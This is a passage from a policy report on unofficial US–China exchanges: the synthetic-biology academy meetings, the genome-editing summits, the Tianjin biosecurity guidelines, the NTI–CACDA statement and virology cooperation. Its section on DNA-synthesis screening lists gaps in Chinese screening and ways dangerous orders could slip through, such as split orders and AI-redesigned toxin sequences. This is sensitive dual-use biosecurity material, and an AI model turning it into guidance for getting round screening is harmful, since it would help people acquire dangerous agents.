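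American think tanks often have financial or political links to people in power, but a scholar in the United States can attack government policy and find another employer. Chinese researchers who stray too far from the official position risk their careers and even their personal safety, according to Grünberg and Stec.

### Limits on contact from both governments

American suspicion led to visa restrictions. In June 2018 the State Department began limiting some Chinese graduate students in fields such as robotics and aviation to one-year visas. In April 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had cancelled or reviewed the visas of as many as 30 Chinese academics and policy experts over the previous year, amid FBI concerns about links to Chinese intelligence. One of them was Zhu Feng, a well-known international relations specialist at Nanjing University.

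These restrictions could keep an undercover officer out, but they also affected people of the kind American hosts invite. The contacts with Chinese officials that make the FBI suspicious of a scholar may also make him valuable at a dialogue. The restrictions may also affect scholars who talked to state security officers after a trip because they felt unable to refuse.

China limits contact in other ways. At a seminar in Beijing in October 2023, prominent Chinese think-tank scholars complained that it was getting harder to obtain permission to travel or deal with foreigners. They also said that having to repeat official messages made it harder to persuade anyone abroad. They appealed to the government's own interests, arguing that the controls made them less effective advocates for China.

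Chinese law also requires foreign groups to have a Chinese sponsor and approval from the police ministry, which makes it difficult for an American host to work only with people outside the state. The revised counter-espionage law of 2023 brought harsh penalties for mishandling sensitive data but did not make clear what counts as sensitive. A Chinese scientist or engineer may decide that sharing even an ordinary dataset with foreigners is not worth the risk.

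Menegazzi predicted in 2015 that Xi's emphasis on loyalty would leave military scholars less room for independent thought when they met foreigners. In November 2017, Chinese participants refused to discuss military cyber operations. Their refusal fits that prediction, although Segal blamed the US indictments.

### Precautions and their costs

Organisers have published little about how they protect their meetings. The confidentiality rule in the cyber talks makes it hard for outsiders to check participants' accounts, but it does not protect against intelligence collection, because people on both sides can still report to their governments.

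A host can invite people from several parts of the Chinese system, as happened for the cyber talks in January 2017, so that one agency is less likely to control what the Americans hear. But the Chinese participants will probably be less frank, because colleagues from other agencies are listening.

Americans can also find out whom their counterparts work for and adjust for it. Ku recommends applying a substantial "MSS discount" to the reliability of most Chinese interlocutors, but warns against cutting off contact. The right size of the discount is hard to know. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, has argued in foreign newspapers that China restrains Russia from using nuclear weapons. Feng Yujun of Fudan University has criticised Russia's invasion of Ukraine and called on China to keep its distance. Grünberg and Stec offer several explanations for such departures from the official line.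 The speaker may be brave, the government may find some dissent useful, or it may have arranged the dissent to make a friendly voice more credible. Americans who always assume the dissent was arranged will be hard to fool, but they will also ignore people who are taking real risks.

A narrow technical agenda reduces the intelligence anyone can collect, because engineers comparing spam filters have few state secrets to reveal. The drawback is that such talks avoid the main disputes.

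The hardest decision is whether to invite former officials. After Mallory's sentencing, the US attorney in the case urged current and former intelligence staff to tell security officials about suspicious approaches. A delegation can follow that advice, but its Chinese guests may then assume that the FBI will hear about any private conversation. Excluding everyone with a current security clearance would not have stopped Mallory, whose clearance had ended more than four years before he went to Shanghai. A ban on anyone who had ever held a clearance would remove much of the risk, but it would also exclude people such as Carter and Blair, whose experience and contacts are a large part of what the Americans bring to these meetings.

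## What did the joint academy meetings on synthetic biology achieve?

Science and engineering academies from the United States, China and Britain held three public meetings on synthetic biology in 2011 and 2012. About 500 people attended, and the academies published a useful summary of the field, but they made no joint recommendations and spent little time on misuse. Academies from the three countries went further on human genome editing. At a summit they hosted in 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Within three years, a Chinese scientist had created such babies. China then tightened its laws, probably because of the resulting scandal rather than the summit statement.

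### DNA synthesis as a dual-use technique

Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to living things. Synthetic biologists design biological parts, such as stretches of DNA with a known function, and put them into cells to make the cells do something useful. In one project, they engineered yeast to help make the malaria drug artemisinin, which is difficult and expensive to extract from plants. Much of this work relies on DNA synthesis. A scientist designs a sequence on a computer, orders the DNA from a company and inserts it into a cell. There were about 50 such companies in 2009, according to *Positioning Synthetic Biology to Meet the Challenges of the 21st Century*, the summary report on the three meetings (Joyce, Mazza and Kendall, 2013).

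Their timeline of the field includes two events that show why DNA synthesis is dual-use. In 2002 researchers made the polio virus genome from chemicals. In 2008 researchers used synthetic DNA to weaken a virus, which could help design vaccines. Someone who wanted a dangerous virus but couldn't steal a sample might use the same methods to build one.

### How the six academies planned the meetings

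The project grew out of a 2009 symposium in Washington that British and American academies held with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The organisers added the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering because China was investing more in biotechnology, according to the US National Academies' online introduction. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy, provided most of the money.

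The US National Academy of Sciences is a private non-profit society with a legal duty to advise the federal government, while the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state body that runs its own research institutes. A Chinese science ministry official described the Chinese academy as the central government's main adviser on science policy. Its tie to the state, like that of Chinese think tanks, gives it access to officials but limits criticism.

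Each country's academies ran the meeting in their own country. According to the National Academies' statement of task for the project, an American committee coordinated with the British and Chinese planners and could make suggestions. The academies therefore didn't have to negotiate a single agenda, but each host could leave out anything awkward. Five of the seven people who planned the Shanghai meeting worked at the Shanghai Institutes for Biological Sciences, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and their programme was almost entirely technical.

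| City | Date | Main subject | Time for ethics, governance and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 13–14 April 2011 | Progress in the field and its prospects | 45 minutes on governance |
| Shanghai | 12–14 October 2011 | Scientific and technical problems | One morning on ethics and law |
| Washington | 12–13 June 2012 | New tools and policy | Two 75-minute sessions, on society and on prudent practice |

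The London agenda, which the National Academies reprinted with the report, had no session on misuse. The Shanghai programme, *Enabling Technology for Synthetic Biology* (National Academies, 2011), lists five 20-minute talks on ethics and law. Two were about intellectual property, and none had biosafety or biosecurity in its title. Speakers may have raised these subjects anyway, but the organisers didn't make them a priority.

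Security got more attention in Washington. The National Academies' *Synthetic Biology for the Next Generation* (2012), the programme for that meeting, lists Edward You of the FBI and Renzong Qiu, a Chinese ethicist, on a panel about science's "social contract". Edward You said that many life scientists had never heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. He described how the FBI talked to amateur biologists and sponsored iGEM, an international student competition, to follow the science and teach participants about security. Other countries could have copied this practical approach, but Joyce and colleagues don't record a Chinese response.

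The meetings were public, unlike the CSIS–CICIR cyber talks, and the report names most of the speakers it quotes, so outsiders can check who spoke and for how long. The speakers included government officials. Xian-en Zhang of China's science ministry appeared in Shanghai and Washington, and Thomas Lee of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, gave an address in Shanghai. But officials speaking in public tend to present their government's plans rather than its doubts. Zhang told the Washington audience that China wanted to lead the field, spent 260 million yuan on it and had set targets for the next five, 10 and 20 years.

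### What the report recommended

The six academies recommended nothing. Joyce and colleagues call their text a "factual summary" and warn that its statements don't necessarily represent the views of the planners, all the participants or the US academies. The proposals in it came from individual speakers:

- Richard Johnson, an American consultant on the US planning committee, wanted a global roadmap for the field, based on consensus.
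- Patrick Boyle of Harvard urged researchers to work with regulators before the number of products became overwhelming.
- Jaydee Hanson of the International Center for Technology Assessment, a Washington non-profit, called for a moratorium on using synthetic biology to change people's genetic makeup.

The report's introduction raises the question of whether synthetic biology creates new biosafety and biosecurity risks, and how anyone might address them, but the report leaves it open. It mentions the most concrete safeguards against misuse in footnotes. Two industry groups adopted codes in 2009 for screening customers and the DNA sequences they order, and the US government issued screening guidance in 2010. These measures predate the meetings, so the meetings didn't produce them. The academies could have asked every Chinese, British and American supplier to adopt such checks, but they didn't.

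The report may also have been less of a joint product than planned. The statement of task promised a "joint report of the six parties" with British and Chinese representatives among its reviewers. But two of the three rapporteurs worked for the US academy, and none of the three reviewers the rapporteurs thanked was at a Chinese institution.

In a 2014 statement on synthetic biology, the IAP, a global network of academies, cited the report as an example of earlier work. But the IAP's members are academies like those that wrote the report, so the citation doesn't show that any government used it. Britain and China both made synthetic biology a funding priority while the meetings were going on, but they had economic reasons to do so, and the speakers were mostly describing strategies that their governments already had.

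The meetings may have mattered more for the contacts they created. Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University spoke at the meetings in Shanghai and Washington and later helped write the Tianjin guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. He might have helped write them anyway, since biologists in his field meet often.

### The 2015 statement on genome editing

The summits on human genome editing are a better test of what academies can do, because their organisers took a position and someone then defied it. Gene editing makes precise changes to the DNA of living cells. If doctors edit a patient's blood cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change. Germline editing alters eggs, sperm or embryos, so a child born from them carries the change in every cell and can pass it on.

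The US National Academies of Sciences and Medicine, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosted the first summit, in Washington in December 2015. Two Chinese scientists, Duanqing Pei and Qi Zhou, served on the organising committee. Its closing statement, published as Issues in Science and Technology's *On Human Gene Editing*, supported laboratory research on edited embryos but said that nobody should use them to start a pregnancy. Clinical use of germline editing would be "irresponsible" unless and until two conditions were met:

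- Scientists had resolved the relevant questions of safety and effectiveness.
- There was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

The committee also wanted regulators to oversee any clinical use. It did not say who would decide whether a consensus existed. It did not call for a ban or a moratorium, and it acknowledged each country's authority to regulate what happens in its jurisdiction. This wording could satisfy both people who opposed germline editing altogether and those who hoped to use it one day, which probably made the statement easier to agree on.

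The committee asked the host academies to set up a permanent international forum that would write guidelines and help countries coordinate. In *Statement by the Co-Sponsoring Presidents of the Summit on Human Gene Editing*, Cicerone, Dzau and colleagues (2015) replied that they were ready to do so. Chunli Bai, president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was one of the four signatories.

### He Jiankui's announcement

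On 26 November 2018, the day before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, its organisers learned that twins had been born in China from edited embryos. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had tried to make the twins resistant to HIV. *Science*'s editorial *Wake-Up Call From Hong Kong* (2018) noted that the embryos had been healthy. *Experts question whether gene-editing experiment followed clinical protocols* (Chen, 2018) reported that the organisers at first said it remained to be seen whether He had followed existing guidance.

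He defended his work at the summit two days later. By the end of the meeting the organisers had become much more critical. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), they called his claim "deeply disturbing" and recommended an independent investigation to verify it. They said the procedure was irresponsible even if the claim was true, citing an inadequate medical reason, a badly designed protocol, poor protection for the people involved and too little transparency.

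David Baltimore, the American biologist who chaired the summit, called the case a failure of self-regulation by scientists, according to Wang, Chen and Li (2018) in China Daily. Critics outside science drew a similar conclusion. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) argued that the 2015 statement was meant to reassure the public that scientists could prevent this kind of experiment.

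### How China and the later summits responded

China opened an investigation, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. In 2020 China's legislature passed a Civil Code that requires medical and scientific work on human genes and embryos to follow state rules and not endanger health or violate ethics. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in a person, with a maximum sentence of seven years in serious cases.

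Like the 2015 statement, the criminal ban distinguishes studying edited embryos from using them to start a pregnancy. This similarity is weak evidence that the statement influenced the ban, because Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 had already prohibited clinics from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction. Those rules lacked serious penalties, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime only after He's experiment, three years after the statement, had embarrassed the country.

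The summits themselves changed less. In Hong Kong the organisers repeated that clinical germline editing was irresponsible for the time being, but added that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials. Their conditions for eventually allowing it included a compelling medical need and long-term follow-up, but no longer included broad societal consensus. The timing of this softer position was odd, though the organisers also asked for enforceable professional standards and an international register of experiments. They called again for a permanent forum, which suggests that the one the academy presidents had offered in 2015 had achieved little.

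The organisers of the third summit, held in London in March 2023, took a firmer line. They concluded that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*.

China's official role in the summits shrank over time. The Academy of Sciences of Hong Kong replaced the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a host in 2018, and the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) lists no Chinese national academy among the conveners. The published statements don't explain why. Chinese scientists still took part after 2015. Pei and the bioethicist Xiaomei Zhai were on the Hong Kong committee.

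### Did the 2015 statement restrain anyone?

The statement did not restrain He Jiankui, who went ahead although neither of the committee's conditions had been met. He kept the work secret, so nobody at the academies had a chance to object. The statement included no reporting requirement and no penalty. The Chinese Academy of Sciences could have disciplined scientists at its own institutes, but He Jiankui worked for a university in Shenzhen.

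The statement may still have restrained other scientists. Someone who considered a similar experiment and decided against it would have no reason to announce it, so one public violation doesn't show how many experiments the statement prevented. Laws, hospital ethics boards and fear of harming a child would also have discouraged such experiments, and many countries had banned germline editing before 2015. Crediting the statement with restraint would require finding scientists who changed their plans because of it.

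The statement's clearest effect was to provide a standard for judging He Jiankui's experiment afterwards. Scientists from several countries, including China, had already said publicly that such an experiment would be irresponsible, so it was hard to accuse his critics of inventing a rule to attack Chinese science. The organisers concluded within days that he had violated international norms. This was useful, but a much smaller achievement than preventing the experiment would have been.

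### Strengths and limits of academy meetings

Academies can attract people whom a think tank would struggle to get. A British minister addressed the London symposium, and Chinese and American officials discussed policy in Washington. The academies' scientific knowledge also makes their statements harder to dismiss. The 2015 committee could explain in detail why gene editing might miss its target or alter only some of an embryo's cells, risks that a diplomat would have to rely on experts to assess. The meetings also reach a large audience. The National Academies reported that more than 1.8 million people watched a Beijing News video stream of the Hong Kong summit.

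The search for consensus makes the results less specific. Twelve people could agree on "broad societal consensus" without agreeing on how to measure it, and the six academies avoided the difficulty by making no recommendations. The genome-editing statements also came from small organising committees. In London, participants received the text by email near the end of the meeting, so it is unclear how many of the roughly 400 people there supported it.

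The academies also avoided security disputes between governments. None of the three synthetic-biology programmes had a session on whether a state might misuse the technology, or on how one country could check another's laboratories. The academies held separate workshops on laboratory safety, but that subject is less sensitive than weapons. Avoiding these disputes probably helped the meetings run smoothly in 2011 and 2012, when official cyber relations were getting worse. For the same reason, the meetings are weak evidence of whether American and Chinese scientists could have discussed biological weapons.

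Britain's presence also makes the meetings an imperfect precedent for US–China dialogue. A third country may make it easier for Chinese and American scientists to cooperate without appearing to make concessions to each other, but it leaves less time for problems that only China and the United States share.

Academies cannot bind scientists who don't work for them, but they can ask organisations that can, such as research funders, hospitals and regulators, to turn a statement into rules. The 2015 committee asked countries to harmonise their regulations but did not name an agency or set a deadline. It could have asked China's health ministry to attach penalties to its 2003 rules. That would have been harder for a joint committee to agree on, but it would have addressed the weakness that China's legislature fixed after the twins were born.

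## What have the unofficial biosecurity talks agreed?

American and Chinese biosecurity experts have jointly produced two public texts. The first is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten voluntary principles for scientists that a Chinese university, an American university and a global network of academies finished in 2021. The guidelines were still in the draft final document of the 2022 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention a day before the conference ended, but delegates then dropped them. The second is a joint statement from a November 2025 meeting in Beijing, in which the signatories call for compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Neither text asks governments to open their programmes to scrutiny, and no public evidence shows that either has changed what laboratories or companies do.

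### When did the Johns Hopkins–Tianjin exchange begin?

Zha Daojiong of Peking University wrote in the South China Morning Post article *Amid tensions over Covid-19 origins, China and the world need to cooperate* that Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security began cooperating in 2012. He said the US State Department and China's foreign ministry had supported the cooperation.

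The ministries' support is well documented only for the later work on the guidelines, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021) dates to January 2021. Zha's 2012 start date is doubtful, because the organisers of a joint meeting in July 2019 said that one of its aims was "to begin a dialogue". Weiwen Zhang, who directs Tianjin's biosafety centre, spoke at the academies' synthetic-biology meeting in Washington in June 2012, so Zha may have been counting informal contacts from then.

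### The July 2019 meeting in Washington

The Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder, paid for the one-day meeting at a Washington hotel, which more than 100 people attended. The organisers' report, *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (Rivers, Cicero and colleagues, 2019), lists speakers including Xiaodong Lyu of the Chinese foreign ministry's disarmament department, Christopher Park of the State Department, and officials from the US health department and the Pentagon's research agency. Because officials took part, the meeting was closer to Track 1.5 than Track II, though they spoke under their own names.

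The speakers broadly agreed that international rules were not keeping up with biology and that governments would need a mixture of laws, guidelines and self-policing by scientists. Some were more specific:

- Youhai Sun, dean of Tianjin University's law school, said that China needed to enforce its rules better and that the 2018 experiment on human embryos had got around them.
- Park said that no single body oversees dual-use technology, so different agencies each deal with part of the risk.
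- James Le Duc, who ran a high-security laboratory in Texas, called human error the greatest source of risk.
- David Relman of Stanford thought some experiments were too dangerous for anyone to do.

Sun's criticism was fairly frank, given that he was a named speaker and a Chinese official was also on the programme. It was probably safer to make because China was already considering a biosafety law, so he was arguing for something the government might do anyway.

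Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins centre, asked whether states have a right to know when another state is doing work that could let a lethal pathogen spread out of control. Rivers and colleagues record no answer. Within months, the origin of COVID-19 made the question much harder to discuss. The organisers had tentatively planned another session in China for 2020, but the pandemic stopped travel, and their next documented project took place online.

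### Who wrote the Tianjin guidelines?

The guidelines started as a Chinese diplomatic initiative. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention hold a review conference about every five years, and in 2006 they agreed to encourage codes of conduct for scientists. At the 2016 conference, China and Pakistan submitted a model code that Tianjin University scholars had drafted. In 2018, the Chinese foreign ministry, the university and the treaty's small support unit held a workshop on it in Tianjin. Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, a North Macedonian diplomat who chaired the treaty's annual meeting that year, suggested naming the proposal after the city, according to *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021).

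Johns Hopkins and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of academies, joined the drafting in January 2021. Peter McGrath, the IAP's coordinator, wrote and edited parts of the text, according to the IAP's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. About 20 experts discussed drafts at online workshops in April and May. The organisers give different numbers for the countries involved, from 15 to more than 20, perhaps because some counts include people who only sent comments.

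The drafters had two earlier models besides the Chinese–Pakistani code, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* (2023). One was the academies' own 2005 statement on biosecurity. The other was the Hague Ethical Guidelines, principles for chemists that the organisation enforcing the chemical weapons treaty commissioned in 2015.

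The IAP endorsed the finished guidelines in July 2021. According to Wang and colleagues, its steering committee did so on behalf of the member academies and encouraged them to build the guidelines into their own codes. An academy could therefore count as an endorser without having changed anything. Mackby and Katakam (2023) wrote in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, in their account of the 2022 conference, that more than 140 academies had adopted the guidelines, which seems too strong.

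### What the ten principles ask for

The guidelines define "scientists" broadly enough to include people who fund, teach, manage or oversee biological research. Several principles are conventional: scientists should obey the law, treat research participants well and explain their work to the public. The principles that bear most directly on misuse are more demanding:

- Scientists should consider security risks at every stage of a project, and their institutions should set up oversight.
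- Scientists and journals should weigh the benefits of publishing a result against the harm someone could do with it.
- Scientists should receive regular training in ethics.
- Research bodies, funders and regulators should make sure that nobody uses their equipment or expertise for harmful purposes.
- Scientists should share good practice across borders and offer their expertise when a biological threat arises.

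A researcher who found the mutations that let bird flu spread among mammals would therefore have to think about how much to publish. But the guidelines don't specify who should make the final decision or when findings should be kept secret. They don't list forbidden experiments, require reporting or set penalties. The drafters wanted a text that any institution could adapt, which made agreement easier but also left fewer specific requirements to violate.

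At the 2019 meeting, Gjorgjinski distinguished codes of ethics, which state aspirations; codes of conduct, which educate; and codes of practice, which are enforceable. The Tianjin guidelines partly serve the first two purposes, but a university or regulator would have to write the enforceable rules itself.

### Why the 2022 conference left them out

Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the guidelines to treaty members in Geneva on 2 September 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. China and Pakistan asked the coming review conference to endorse the guidelines and encourage their voluntary use. They also wanted members to share their experience of spreading the guidelines and report back to the following conference, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines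 for Codes of Conduct* (2021).

China had its own reasons to promote the guidelines. Wang's *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity* reported that China was arguing with the United States about the origin of COVID-19 and wanted a bigger role in biosecurity governance. Zha thought that the history of cooperation with Johns Hopkins would help dispel suspicions that Beijing was scheming. Johns Hopkins may therefore have helped most by making the guidelines more credible, rather than by helping to word them. Tianjin University reported that Johns Hopkins helped to organise an event during the conference's first week, in November 2022, which the Chinese foreign ministry sponsored to win support for endorsing the guidelines.

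At expert meetings in 2021, many states had already supported endorsing the guidelines, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. The draft final document of 15 December 2022 encouraged governments to use elements of the guidelines, but the version that delegates adopted the next day did not mention them.

The conference worked by consensus, so any member could block a text. Russia wanted the document to address its allegations about biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, which Ukraine and the United States rejected. On 14 December Iran rejected most of the section on future work, and an Iranian delegate blamed sanctions. Two days later Russia refused the section that reviewed the treaty article by article, and the conference dropped it, according to *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), a report from CBW Events, a website that covers treaty meetings.

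Leonardo Bencini, the Italian president of the conference, had told delegates on the second-last day that he would keep an amendment if nobody objected and otherwise go back to wording from earlier conferences, CBW Events reported. Earlier wording could support codes of conduct in general, but it couldn't mention guidelines that scientists finished in 2021.

No published account names a country that objected to the guidelines. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) lists their endorsement among several proposals with broad support that negotiators removed to reach consensus. Negotiators therefore probably dropped it as part of the wider bargaining, though a government could have opposed the guidelines in private. Nothing suggests that the United States did, since Mackby and Katakam describe the guidelines as a Chinese initiative with American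 support. Li said he regretted the omission.

The treaty's members may have another chance to consider the guidelines. The 2022 conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, and its agenda includes scientific developments and the national rules that carry out the treaty, according to Lentzos's *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation*. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the group was still meeting in August 2026. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

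### Has anyone used the guidelines?

The organisers published the guidelines in six languages, and the IAP and an international union of biochemists sent them to their members. At the 2022 conference, China's delegation, Tianjin University and London Metropolitan University held a briefing on using security education to support the guidelines.

No university rulebook, grant conditions or national regulation citing them has surfaced, so there is no direct evidence that they have been used. Institutions could have borrowed ideas without saying so, but many already had similar codes, so a resemblance would be weak evidence of borrowing.

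The chemists' Hague guidelines seem to have done better. In the InterAcademy Partnership's *Biological Weapons Convention Should Endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, supporters of the Tianjin text say that major professional associations built the Hague principles into chemists' training, partly because the chemical weapons organisation supported them. The biological treaty has no such organisation, only a support unit that had three staff in 2022 and gained permission to hire a fourth. Endorsing the Tianjin text in 2022 would have helped, but with much less practical backing.

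The guidelines have the clearest documented route into diplomacy of any unofficial biosecurity work. The text began as a draft by Tianjin scholars, was revised with Johns Hopkins and the IAP, and then became an official working paper and a draft conference document. The joint drafting changed the text and widened its support, but it did not originate the proposal, which China and Pakistan had put on the treaty's agenda about four years before Johns Hopkins began working on it.

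### The NTI–CACDA dialogue

NTI, an American non-profit, and its Chinese partner CACDA first brought their experts together online on 2 April 2024. More than 20 people from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations took part. NTI reported that they spent some of the time defining key terms. This was sensible because biosafety and biosecurity are easy to confuse in either language. Zha noted that Chinese has a separate term, *shengwu anbao*, for protecting dangerous organisms from theft or misuse, but that people often treat the two ideas as interchangeable.

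The second online meeting, on 14–15 January 2025, covered oversight of dual-use research, DNA-synthesis screening, the combination of AI with biology, and training for younger specialists. The two organisations met in Beijing that November, and their discussion produced a joint statement.

NTI lists no officials among the participants in Beijing, so this was a Track II meeting. CACDA is probably tied to the foreign ministry and so could have passed on the results, but nobody has shown that it did. Jaime Yassif of NTI and Dai Huaicheng of CACDA chaired the talks and signed the statement. By the time NTI announced the statement, Yassif was no longer NTI's vice president for biology, so someone else may have to rebuild the personal contacts. The two organisations plan to keep meeting.

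### What the joint statement proposes

The signatories are worried that advances in biology and AI will make it easier for malicious people to cause harm. They limit their appeal to misuse by "non-state actors", which means terrorists, criminals and anyone else who isn't working for a government. They make seven requests of the international community, in the text that NTI published:

1. Treat cooperation against non-state misuse of biology as a priority.
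2. Join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those from AI.
3. Pay for biosecurity research, including technical safeguards on AI tools for biology.
4. Pursue mandatory screening of DNA orders and of the customers who place them.
5. Help experts to write joint standards for overseeing dual-use research.
6. Develop national and international rules against the creation of mirror life.
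7. Keep training new biosecurity specialists through exchanges and workshops.

The third request concerns AI systems that can, for example, design new proteins. People could use these systems to find better medicines or more harmful toxins. NTI has elsewhere proposed managed access as one safeguard, under which developers give the riskiest tools only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

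Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one. Scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. The signatories say nobody should ever create such organisms.

The requests on DNA screening and mirror life are the most specific. Most of the others are aims that few governments would oppose. The statement sets no deadlines, and it addresses the "international community" rather than the two governments, so no ministry has to reply. The signatories also want screening rules to fit each country's laws and practices, so China and the United States could both claim to comply while running very different systems.

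NTI had already promoted a common international system for screening DNA orders at the 2022 treaty conference, before these talks. The new element is that CACDA signed a text containing the word "mandatory".

According to its website, NTI has since set up a working group on how to test AI systems for dangerous biological abilities, with experts from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. This is close to what the statement recommends. But NTI's partner in the group is Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, so it isn't clear that the CACDA talks contributed to the group's creation.

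### How DNA-synthesis screening works

A company that makes DNA to order can look for danger in both the order and the customer. A careful check goes roughly like this:

1. The company confirms who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of genes from dangerous organisms and toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist decides whether the danger is real. Harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous relatives, so false alarms are common.
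4. The company fills the order, asks for more information or refuses. After a refusal it may also alert the authorities.

In a webinar in October 2025, a month before the Beijing meeting, Weiwen Zhang described how far Chinese companies fall short of this. His slides in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025) summarise a survey of the Chinese industry that ended in March 2025.

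| What Zhang found | How it could let a dangerous order through |
|---|---|
| Companies use different minimum lengths, such as 50 or 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) | A buyer could order pieces too short for a company to check and join them later |
| Databases are local, with monthly or even yearly updates | A newly identified danger may be missing |
| Screening isn't done in real time, although making the DNA typically takes a day | The DNA could be ready before anyone has finished checking it |
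| Companies rely too much on who the customer is and lack expert judgement | Someone with bad intentions at a respected institute could get approval |
| Standards are lower for domestic orders than for international ones | A buyer inside China faces weaker checks |

Cost is part of the problem. Zhang reports that profit margins are very low and that companies worry about what a legal requirement would cost them. Under a voluntary system, companies that screen carefully are at a disadvantage because they are slower and more expensive than competitors that don't. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage within one country, but buyers could still order from abroad. By Zhang's figures, China had only about an eighth of the world market in 2023, so suppliers elsewhere would need similar rules.

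Some problems would remain even if every company followed the law. A buyer can split an order among several companies, none of which sees enough to become suspicious. Software that looks for similar sequences may miss a toxin that an AI tool has redesigned to work the same way with a different sequence. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine may not need to order the DNA.

The joint statement doesn't specify the minimum length companies should check, who should maintain the database or how one company could warn others about a customer it had refused. These details are technical enough for Track II, so experts from the two countries could usefully settle them at their next meetings. Zhang's willingness to describe the gaps in public suggests that Chinese specialists are able to discuss them.

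### Why the talks stop at non-state actors

Terrorism, like spam, is easy for the United States and China to discuss because both could be victims and neither has to admit anything. The measures are also easy to separate from military secrets because each government can regulate its own DNA companies without letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

An agreement about state weapons programmes would need a way to detect cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and the United States rejected a draft protocol for one in 2001. The 2022 conference also gave experts a good reason to avoid accusing governments, because the dispute over Russia's allegations helped keep a whole section out of the final document, including parts unrelated to Ukraine. A small dialogue that opened with claims about Chinese or American military laboratories might not meet again.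 Its members would also have little to contribute, since those who knew the facts would not be free to share them.

In his commentary on the guidelines, Zha had suggested that biosafety, which covers laboratory accidents, could be an "icebreaker" if biosecurity, which covers deliberate misuse, was too sensitive. NTI and CACDA later took mostly the opposite approach. None of their seven requests is specifically about laboratory accidents, although their announcement mentions accidents and the proposed standards for dual-use research could help to prevent them. Neither organisation has explained this, but the dispute over COVID-19 is a likely reason. Talks about accidents can quickly turn to whether one in Wuhan caused the pandemic, whereas the two sides can discuss terrorists without implicating either government.

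This limits what the talks can achieve. DNA screening would do little to stop a state weapons programme, which could make its own DNA. The line between state and non-state risks is also less clear than the statement implies, because governments fund or run many of the laboratories that do dual-use research. Joint standards for that research would have to either cover or exclude military laboratories, and the signatories do not say which.

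Mirror life is the exception, because the signatories oppose its creation by anyone, which on its face includes governments. This was probably easier to agree on because neither country has a mirror organism to give up or a past accident to explain.

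## Why did US–China virology cooperation collapse?

Cooperation on viruses collapsed because the two countries disputed who had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and their joint work became evidence in that dispute. American officials demanded records from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and the institute stopped cooperating. The US government then cut off funding to the institute and later to EcoHealth Alliance, the American group that had paid for some of the institute's research. The relationship had weakened before the outbreak, when the US government withdrew most of its disease-control staff from Beijing. Some training of Chinese disease investigators has continued, and the two governments renewed their science agreement in a narrower form in December 2024.

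### How the two countries worked together

SARS, a severe coronavirus disease, spread from southern China in 2003, and Chinese officials were slow to report it. The outbreak gave both governments a reason to cooperate, because China needed better disease surveillance and the United States wanted earlier warning of the next epidemic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept an office in Beijing. It also placed an American epidemiologist inside China's disease-control agency, where she advised a training programme for outbreak investigators, according to KFF's *CDC Epidemiologist Embedded With China's Disease Control Agency Left Post In July*.

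EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studies diseases passing from wildlife to people, provided a more direct link to Wuhan. In May 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, gave it a grant to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect humans. The grant was worth about $3.7 million by 2020. *NIH oversight of EcoHealth grant rapped* (Brainard, 2023) reported that $600,000 of the grant had gone to the Wuhan institute.

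The US health department's Office of Inspector General found that EcoHealth staff met people from the institute in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, and travelled to Wuhan at least once a year. Its audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), is the best single source on the grant.

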